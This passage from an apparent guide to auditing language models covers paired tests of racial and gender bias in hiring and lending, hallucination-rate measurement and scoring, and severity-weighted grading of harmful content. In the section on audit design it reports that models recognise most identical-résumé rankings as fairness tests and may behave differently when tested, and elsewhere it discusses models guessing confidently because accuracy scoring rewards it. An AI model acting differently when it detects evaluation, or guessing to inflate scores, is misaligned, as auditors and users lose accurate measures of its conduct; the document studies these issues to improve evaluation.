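Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models this way. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a screening call. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always gave its most likely answer.

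If both candidates in a pair get a "yes", or both get a "no", the pair adds nothing to the gap between the groups. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a callback, $c$ the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and $n$ the number of all pairs. The gap in callback rates is then

$$\frac{b-c}{n}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so the gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

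McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference between $b$ and $c$. If names had no consistent effect, each pair with differing decisions would be equally likely to favour either candidate, like the toss of a coin. In 1,396 tosses one would expect about 698 heads, give or take 19, and 953 is far outside that range. The usual test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

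When names have no consistent effect, it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is 186.

| Model and release date | Only White name called back | Only Black name called back | Gap (points) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
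| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 104 |

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. GPT-4o-mini called back about 48% of candidates. If an auditor treated its decisions as two unrelated groups of 24,024 and used the test for a difference between two rates, the gap of 0.61 points would give a $z$ of only 1.3, which chance alone would exceed nearly a fifth of the time. Most of the variation in that calculation comes from some candidates suiting their jobs better than others. McNemar's test removes it by comparing each candidate with an identical one, and the same gap becomes equivalent to a $z$ of 4.8. (The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, but Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they allowed for that.)

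Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two favoured them by margins that were no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models, and four showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias when training their models, then moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but their sample includes only one model from 2023, so it provides little evidence about how models of that period behaved.

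A gap in percentage points also has to be compared with the callback rate, since the same gap is proportionally larger when fewer candidates are called back. GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of candidates, and its adverse impact ratio was about 0.98. The employers in Boston and Chicago called back far fewer, and their ratio was 0.67.

GPT-5.4-mini treated the two candidates differently in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Its result was null because these differences went in each direction almost equally often, so names may still have affected its decisions. Some of the differences may be responses to particular names rather than to race. Others may be noise, since identical requests can return different answers, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They repeated some of their prompts unchanged to get a baseline for this noise. Swapping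 one White name for another and counting how many decisions change would give a second useful baseline.

### Why audits disagree

Other audits have found smaller gaps, no gaps, or gaps in the opposite direction. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) studied how much of this disagreement comes from how the tester asks the question. They were following up a result from *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid. Models in that test favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of those claimants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main test before collecting data. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates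 in groups of four.

Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. They made 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups, of which about two would look significant by chance, and none was significant after correcting for this. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2. This is compatible with the smaller gaps that Gao and colleagues found in recent models, but not with an average gap of 2 points across these five models. On the rating scale, Black names scored 0.047 points higher in hiring, a difference just short of significance after correction.

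Finding no gap is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings. Their method measured a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. They also tested whether they could rule out a penalty as large as the 0.067 places reported for Asian claimants in the charity test. With 12,000 extra entries, they could rule it out for Black names in hiring. They could not rule it out in lending or triage, where the rankings were too imprecise.

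#### Ties and the order of candidates

If two candidates have identical qualifications, a side-by-side comparison should result in a tie. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and their models tied every group of identical applications, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. To get information from rankings, they had to mix names with applications of varying quality and balance the combinations.

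Forbidding ties can produce a spurious disparity. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine openly available models on résumés with different cultural backgrounds. When the models had to choose one candidate, they overwhelmingly picked whichever was presented first, and the selection rates implied an adverse impact ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator. When ties were allowed, most models tied at least 94% of pairs and the apparent disparity disappeared.

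The order in which candidates are listed can create a false disparity. Suppose a model picks the first-listed candidate 80% of the time and names have no effect on its choices. If the White candidate comes first in 60% of pairs, the model will choose White candidates in 56% of pairs and Black candidates in 44%. The adverse impact ratio is 0.79, even though race has no effect on the model's choices. Showing every pair in both orders removes the problem. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic difference, though the two estimates were too uncertain to show which was larger. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found that order changed which of two résumés a model chose, but they found little or no bias by name, including for Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

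Forced choices still matter if an employer's software has to pick one candidate, for example to fill the last interview slot. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without the option to abstain. When they had to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models selected White men least often overall, although GPT-5 was nearly even. When they could abstain, GPT-5 declined to choose in 98% of equal pairs for software-engineering jobs, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 18%. Small models therefore make more arbitrary choices, so there are more cases where a name can affect the decision. Llama-3.1-8B also had the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit.

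A model that can't tell candidates apart can easily abstain when they are equally qualified. The larger Llama-3.3-70B correctly abstained on 96% of the equal pairs, but when one candidate had a single extra qualification, it picked the better one only about half the time, and nearly all its failures were abstentions. A tester also has to check that the model responds to qualifications, because a screener that rejected everybody would pass any paired test.

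#### The cue, the outcome and the setting

A name is a fairly weak signal of identity. Castleman and colleagues found that models abstained less often when the résumé gave the candidate's race or gender explicitly, such as through an award from a professional association for that group. Keita and colleagues changed several cues together and asked for a salary estimate instead of a callback. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. In all five models they tested, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callback test.

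These results need not conflict, because the studies measured different outcomes and used different cues. Keita and colleagues gave men and women different titles and pronouns, but also different descriptions, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". In a follow-up, they varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where these identity details had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, so the full gap overstates the effect of gender alone.

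The wording of the job advertisement can reverse a bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalise them. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates were then up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

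Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open-ended question about what each request was for, the models identified 89% of the rankings of identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the rankings that mixed candidates of different quality and none of the single applications. Single applications, as in Gao and colleagues' audit, are therefore a more natural test than four copies of one résumé under four names.

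Even a carefully planned paired test can give a misleading result. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran seemed to find a rating penalty of 0.32 standard deviations against Black names. They then discovered that their schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications more often. When they compared names on the same applications, the penalty fell to 0.01 standard deviations.

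### Paired tests on loan applications

For loans, the tester matches financial details instead of work histories. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage prompts in which the credit score, income, loan amount and other risk factors stay the same and the name signals that the applicant is Black or White. Vohra and Ravikiran's lending test also used names and found no significant difference in approvals. The models rated Black names slightly higher, by 0.045 points out of 5, but this difference was also not significant after correction.

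Studies that state race directly have found larger effects. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), models recommended interest rates for simulated applicants who differed only in whether the prompt called them Black or White. For three of the models, the average difference was at least as large as a historical gap of 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points). Real applications to a lender's model would not normally state race, so the study tests for bias under unusually clear conditions.

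*Hidden in the Reasons* instead changes a proxy for identity, the applicant's neighbourhood. It takes 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and presents each to four small models twice, once with the original neighbourhood's details and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area, keeping the applicant's finances the same. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from White neighbourhoods. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version, which would leave the applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the disparity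 and sometimes increased it.

Llama-3.1-8B thus penalised minority neighbourhoods in lending but favoured Black names in hiring. The mortgage prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which a model might treat as a sign of risk even if it would not treat a name that way. The mortgage test also used applications that real lenders had denied. Such applications are more likely to be borderline cases, where a small influence can change the decision, so the gap among all applicants could be smaller.

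### What a paired test misses

A paired test changes only the applicant's identity, so it can miss disparities caused by other differences between groups. Suppose a screening model accepts everyone with a degree and rejects everyone else, and that 60% of applicants in one group have degrees, compared with 45% in another. Swapping names never changes a decision, so the paired gap is zero, but the adverse impact ratio among the real applicants is 0.75. If the job doesn't require a degree, the employer is turning away qualified people from the second group at a higher rate.

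Holding the rest of the résumé fixed also hides the effect of proxies. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random and found that applicants from richer or Whiter neighbourhoods got more callbacks. Black and White names had the same mix of addresses, so neighbourhood contributed nothing to the 3.2-point gap. But in a segregated city, real Black applicants would more often have an address that lowered their chances. Such clues remain when names are removed. Chen and Xiao's models identified the intended cultural background about 76% of the time from descriptions of interests and community activities, although the background then changed suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100. A tester can vary a proxy deliberately, as *Hidden in the Reasons* does with neighbourhoods, but must first decide which details are proxies and which are real qualifications.

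In many companies a recruiter also reviews the model's recommendation, and could correct a bias, ignore it or add another. Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that biased recommendations change the decisions of people reviewing résumés, so human review is not a reliable safeguard. Small changes in a model's scores may also not affect who gets an interview. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the staffing company ManpowerGroup, added signs of characteristics such as age, gender and disability to the résumés of 100 invented candidates. The candidates' scores and places on the shortlist stayed within the study's limits, although a measure of movement within the ranking gave borderline results. Similarly, a paired test of callbacks can't show who gets the job or what they are paid.

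A paired test leaves these things out in order to isolate a cause. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that employers know more about applicants than researchers do, so a racial gap in ordinary records could always reflect something the employer saw and the researcher did not. Adding more controls can reduce that doubt but never remove it. In a paired test there is no unrecorded difference between the applicants, because the tester wrote both applications. The tester also doesn't have to guess anyone's race or wait to see who performs well, and can run the test before an employer uses the model on real applicants. If an employer's records show a gap and a well-designed paired test does not, the next things to check are the qualifications the model rewards and the proxies it may be using.

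## Measuring how often a model states falsehoods

Unlike disparity, which an auditor can find by comparing a model's decisions with one another, falsehoods have to be checked against something outside the model, such as an encyclopaedia, a document the user supplied or a library catalogue. People use "hallucination" for a failure on any of these checks, but a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

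### Three meanings of hallucination

"Hallucination" most commonly means a claim that is false about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Short-answer tests measure this kind of hallucination by comparing each answer with one the tester knows to be correct.

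"Hallucination" can also mean a claim that a supplied document does not support. If a user asks for a summary of a contract and the summary adds a 30-day notice period that the contract never mentions, the model has hallucinated in this sense, even if the parties agreed on 30 days somewhere else. A faithful summary of a mistaken newspaper article contains false claims but no unsupported ones. Google's FACTS Grounding test measures this kind of hallucination. The model answers a request using a long document, and other models judge whether the document supports the whole answer.

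In the third meaning, the model invents a source, such as a court case or a journal article. A tester can look up every citation to check whether the source exists and, if it does, whether it supports the claim. Most of the evidence so far comes from courts. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases received sanctions of more than $110,000. These counts can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers write with AI. The increase could come from more lawyers using AI or more opponents checking citations, even if the models were inventing fewer of them.

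### Short questions with one right answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one of the main short-answer tests, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on subjects including law, health and software engineering, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous. Each question has a single short answer, such as a name, date or number. The models have no search tool and are told to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

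One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader, another language model, marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grader records an abstention.

### One model, several hallucination rates

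After the grader labels every answer, the tester must choose what to divide the number of wrong answers by. The table shows two invented models that each answered 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Abstained | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 37.5% | 20% |
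| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 16.7% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 30 |

All three percentages are called the "hallucination rate". False answers as a share of all questions show how often a user would receive a falsehood. False answers as a share of attempted questions show how far to trust an answer the model gives. Artificial Analysis uses false answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly, which shows how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one. Model A scores higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and model B scores higher on right minus wrong.

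A hallucination rate that divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly can get worse when a model learns more. If model A learned the answers to the 20 questions on which it abstained, it would have 70 right and 30 wrong. Users would receive no more falsehoods than before, but the rate would rise from 60% to 100%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was similarly more accurate than Fable 5 but had a higher hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the AA-Omniscience questions and answered 67.2% of all the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, meaning that it gave false answers to 72.6% of the 32.8% of questions it didn't get right. That is 23.8% of all questions and 25.5% of those it attempted. Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, and the two models tied when wrong answers were subtracted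 from right ones. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 likewise scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the test, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

News reports often get the denominator of a hallucination rate wrong. Voss writes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but the 4.2% is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Since it answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, it gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

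### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Many tests report only accuracy, so a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model then always does at least as well by guessing as by abstaining. For example, a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers compete on these scores, so they train and select models in ways that favour guessing.

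Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it has to be before answering, and to set the penalty to match. If the confidence target is $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds the target. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper lists 2 for this target, but its formula and United Nations University's explanation of the proposal both give 3. Model A scores 50 − 90, or −40, and model B scores 40 − 30, or +10.

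Accuracy is the score under this rule at $t = 0$, where a wrong answer loses no points, and right minus wrong is the score at $t = 0.5$, where it loses 1 point. Models A and B tie at $t = 1/3$, where a wrong answer loses half a point. Model A is therefore better for anyone who would act on an answer with less than a one-third chance of being right, and model B is better for anyone more cautious.

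This comparison assumes that both models give the same answers whatever the target. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the target in each question so that the model can adjust. Model A might abstain far more often if it were told that each mistake loses 3 points. A tester can check whether the model adjusts correctly by repeating the test at several targets. Stating the target also avoids arguing over how bad a wrong answer is, which depends on who is asking and why.

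Kalai and colleagues think new hallucination tests will achieve little while the best-known tests still reward guessing. Some evidence supports their account of the incentives. In a study Ravikumar cites, training models to reason reduced their ability to abstain by 24% on average, although that figure comes from only two pairs of models. Ravikumar considers better scoring necessary but not sufficient, because it changes how people rank models and does not directly change how developers train them.

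At least one prominent ranking now penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the company's overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. With these weights, model A would score 7.0 out of 15 and model B 8.2.

### Current results

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, scores a model by the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so a model that always abstains scores zero. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got more questions right (39%, against 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus), but it gave false answers to 81% of the rest, or about half of the whole test.

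Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranking with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it gives false answers to about 12% of the questions. The company has cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the rise in scores.

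Most of this improvement seems to come from the newer model knowing more. Fable 5.2's figures imply that it gives a false answer to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus on the original test. The remaining questions are harder, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the newer model is better at abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) also attributed Fable 5's lead in June mainly to higher accuracy. It generally finds that larger models are more accurate, at least among those whose size is public.

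Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. When they can't answer a question correctly, they nearly always abstain or give a partly correct answer. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%, but it is a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers and abstains on most questions. Because a model can get a low hallucination rate by abstaining often, the rate is of little use without the model's accuracy.

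Developers could raise their scores by training on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. The company checked for this by comparing 86 models' scores on its published and private questions, and the average difference was only 0.2 points.

Besides the document test, Google's FACTS benchmarks include questions that the model answers from memory, questions it answers with a search tool, and questions about images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that, in the late 2025 results, the best models got facts wrong about a third of the time and search tools helped. But a model can miss a point on these tests without stating a falsehood, for example by declining to answer, so the share of false answers is probably below a third.

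### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can abstain at the right times only if it has some indication of which of its answers are wrong. Testers can measure its confidence by asking it for a percentage, or by asking it the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. In a calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

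Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, explain why calibration is not enough. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It would answer every question if the confidence target were 0.5 and none if it were 0.75.

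The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination (a statistical term, unrelated to unfair treatment). The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, models mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

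This range is too low for a model to remove most of its errors without also withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 390 of the 750 it would get right on 1,000 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28%, and the share would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

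Real models show the same trade-off, though training can reduce it. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of teaching small models to abstain. A common one is to train a model to refuse the questions it previously got wrong. The paper's own method, VeriFY, trains the model to draft an answer, generate and answer a related question, answer the original question again, and abstain if its two answers to the original question conflict. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, an openly available model, on a set of trivia questions. A "lost" answer is one that the original model got right and the retrained model withheld.

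| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Right | Wrong | Lost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 77.8% | – |
| Trained to refuse | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 90.3% | 82.8% |
| VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 88.4% | 93.9% |

Precision here is the share of attempted answers that are right. Recall is the share of known answers that the model gives, or right answers divided by right answers plus lost ones (those it knows but doesn't give). VeriFY left a few more wrong answers than refusal training did, but it lost only about a third as many right ones.

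Yona and colleagues suggest that a model can answer and say it is unsure, instead of abstaining. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations. A tester who adopts this definition has to grade the model's expressed confidence as well as its claims, and has to guard against a model that hedges everything. Yona and colleagues therefore want a model to express more doubt when it is less likely to give the same answer if asked again. A model that confidently repeats the same mistake every time would pass this check, and they call such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix.

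### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single grade of right or wrong loses most of the information. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a text into short factual claims and calculates the share that a reliable source supports. They applied it to biographies and found that Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in the ones ChatGPT wrote. A claim missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported even if it is true, so the other 42% were not all false.

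SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, replaced the fixed source with web searches. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, drops those that are irrelevant to the question, and searches for evidence on the rest. The researchers also addressed a weakness of FActScore, which is that a model can get a perfect score by writing one safe sentence. If $S$ claims have support, $N$ do not, and a reader would want about $K$ facts, then

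$$P=\frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

Here $P$ is precision, the share of claims that are supported, $R_K$ is recall, and the last measure combines them. Suppose a long biography makes 20 claims, of which 17 are supported, and a short one makes 5, all supported. If the reader wants 20 facts, the long biography scores 0.85 and the short one 0.40. If the reader wants only 5, the long one scores 0.92 and the short one 1. Choosing $K$ means judging how many facts readers need, and the choice can change which model scores higher.

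Many answers can contain an error even when the error rate per claim is low. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one false claim. Precision also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a false report of a criminal conviction.

More recent methods often start from facts the tester already has. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes people, businesses, paintings and other subjects from a large database. It asks a model to write about 200 words on each and to include three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. Software first compares the answer with the subject's Wikipedia description, to catch answers about the wrong person or thing. It then checks whether the answer contains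 each of the three facts. The first check agreed with human judgement 79% of the time and the second 88%.

This approach takes much less work than searching for evidence on every claim, but it gives an answer that omits a fact the same mark as one that states it wrongly. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model wrote falsehoods. The second check also ignores everything else in the 200 words, so a false claim about Williams's education would not lower the score.

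Some tests of professional work apply a stricter rule. In Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey LAB, a test of legal tasks, three judges compare each finished document with the source files, and a document with any material hallucination gets no credit, however good the rest is. That suits a legal brief, where one invented fact can ruin the argument, but the score doesn't show how many false claims a failed document contained.

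### Questions about real people

Models are more likely to invent facts about obscure people than about famous ones. Kalai and colleagues explain this by looking at the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. After this stage, the model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can lower this rate by teaching the model to abstain, but it often doesn't. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

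A tester who asks only about celebrities will therefore underestimate the error rate for everybody else. KGHaluBench partly corrects for this by estimating how well known each subject is, from measures such as Wikipedia page views, and giving more credit for harder questions. But all its subjects have entries in a public database, and most people do not. For a private person, the tester may have no reliable reference answer. The tester can instead ask about invented people, since any specific biographical claim about them is false and the only correct response is to abstain.

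The severity of the claim matters too, especially as some false statements about people lead to defamation suits or data-protection complaints. A false accusation of a crime can lose someone their job, which is far more serious than a wrong dissertation title. The accusation may still harm them even if the model said it was unsure, so a test that counts only confident errors could miss some of the most harmful answers.

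### Hard test questions and ordinary use

One objection to these tests is that their questions are much harder than the ones people normally ask. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues deliberately sought questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried candidate questions on models from many leading developers to make sure the final set was hard enough. The models also had to answer without a search tool, which many chatbots now have. Jackson and colleagues caution against assuming that their groupings of reliable and unreliable models would hold for questions of a different difficulty.

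In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI estimated how often its models make factual errors in ordinary use. It ran several models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on, and had a grading model check the replies for errors. GPT-5's reasoning version made at least one major error in 4.8% of replies, compared with 22% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. Counting minor errors as well, 4.5% of its individual claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 gave false answers to about half of the questions. The results differ because the two tests used different questions, differed in browsing access and counted errors differently.

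The estimate for ordinary use is limited by the accuracy of the grader, which agreed with human checkers about 75% of the time. It is also an average over everything people ask. Many requests, such as rewording an email, give a model little chance to get a fact wrong, so someone who mostly asks about obscure case law should expect a higher rate.

Easy questions can also reveal errors if the tester repeats them. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%. A single mistake fails a question, so the remaining 7.6% is not the rate at which the model gives wrong answers. If a model had a 99.9% chance of answering each question correctly and the tester asked each one 100 times, the model would get only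 about 90% of the questions right on every try.

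## Measuring harmful content by severity and frequency

A chatbot can also harm people with text that isn't false, for example by explaining how to make a nerve agent or by encouraging a user to self-harm. Such replies vary in frequency and severity. A tester who wants a single number has to combine the two, and the method used can change which of two systems looks safer.

### From a written policy to a label

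The tester first needs a written policy that defines harmful content. AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI tests with companies and universities, has one of the more detailed public policies. The policy has twelve categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Five cover content that could lead to physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five cover non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, so a company can leave them out if they don't matter for its product.

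For most crimes, the policy allows a reply to give information but not to enable, encourage or endorse the crime. A story in which one bank robber urges another to go through with a heist is acceptable, but a chatbot that urges its user to rob a bank breaks the policy. The rules for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice are cruder. Graders check only for a disclaimer, so they pass a dangerously wrong dose with a warning attached and fail sound advice without one. Ghosh and colleagues say they did not develop the categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

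A grader then applies the policy to each reply. AILuminate's graders decide only whether a reply violates the policy, while a severity scale would also record how bad it is. A simple scale for hateful text might give 0 to a harmless reply, 1 to a stereotype, 2 to a demeaning insult and 3 to a call for violence. Ghosh and colleagues list a graded label as a possible improvement. They also describe an alternative way to grade replies about suicide, developed by Brainstorm, a psychiatric research group at Stanford. It accounts for how strongly the user's message suggests suicidal thoughts, since a reply that is harmless to a novelist may be dangerous to someone in crisis.

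### Shares, averages and worst cases

Once every reply has a label, the tester can report the share of replies at or above some severity level, the average severity, or the worst reply among several to the same prompt. RealToxicityPrompts, an early example of the worst-case approach from 2020, gave language models the beginnings of sentences, sampled 25 continuations of each and scored them with Perspective API, a Google tool built to moderate online comments. It reported the average of the highest scores and the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. A Perspective score estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. Worst-case scores rise with the number of samples, so testers can't compare the worst of 25 with the worst of 100.

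These summaries can rank systems differently. In an invented example, systems A and B each give 10,000 replies. System A produces 100 mild harms and system B produces 5 severe ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild harms | 100 | 0 |
| Severe harms | 0 | 5 |
| Share of replies with any harm | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of replies with severe harm | 0% | 0.05% |
| Chance of any harm in 25 random replies | 22% | 1.2% |
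| Total, if a mild harm counts 1 and a severe one 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Total, if a mild harm counts 1 and a severe one 50 | 100 | 250 |

System B looks half as harmful as system A with a weight of 10 for severe harms, and two and a half times as harmful with a weight of 50. The totals are equal at a weight of 20, so the choice between the systems depends on whether one severe harm is worse than 20 mild ones. If the mild harms are rude jokes and the severe ones are instructions for suicide, most people would say it is. Dividing the totals by 10,000 gives average severity, which depends on the weights in the same way. A tester who averages labels of 1, 2 and 3 is also choosing weights, and assumes that a call for violence is only three times as bad as a stereotype.

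If one system has a smaller share of harmful replies at or above every severity level, it has the lower weighted total under any weights that increase with severity. Publishing the number of replies at each level lets readers check whether this condition holds and apply their own weights if it doesn't, as with systems A and B.

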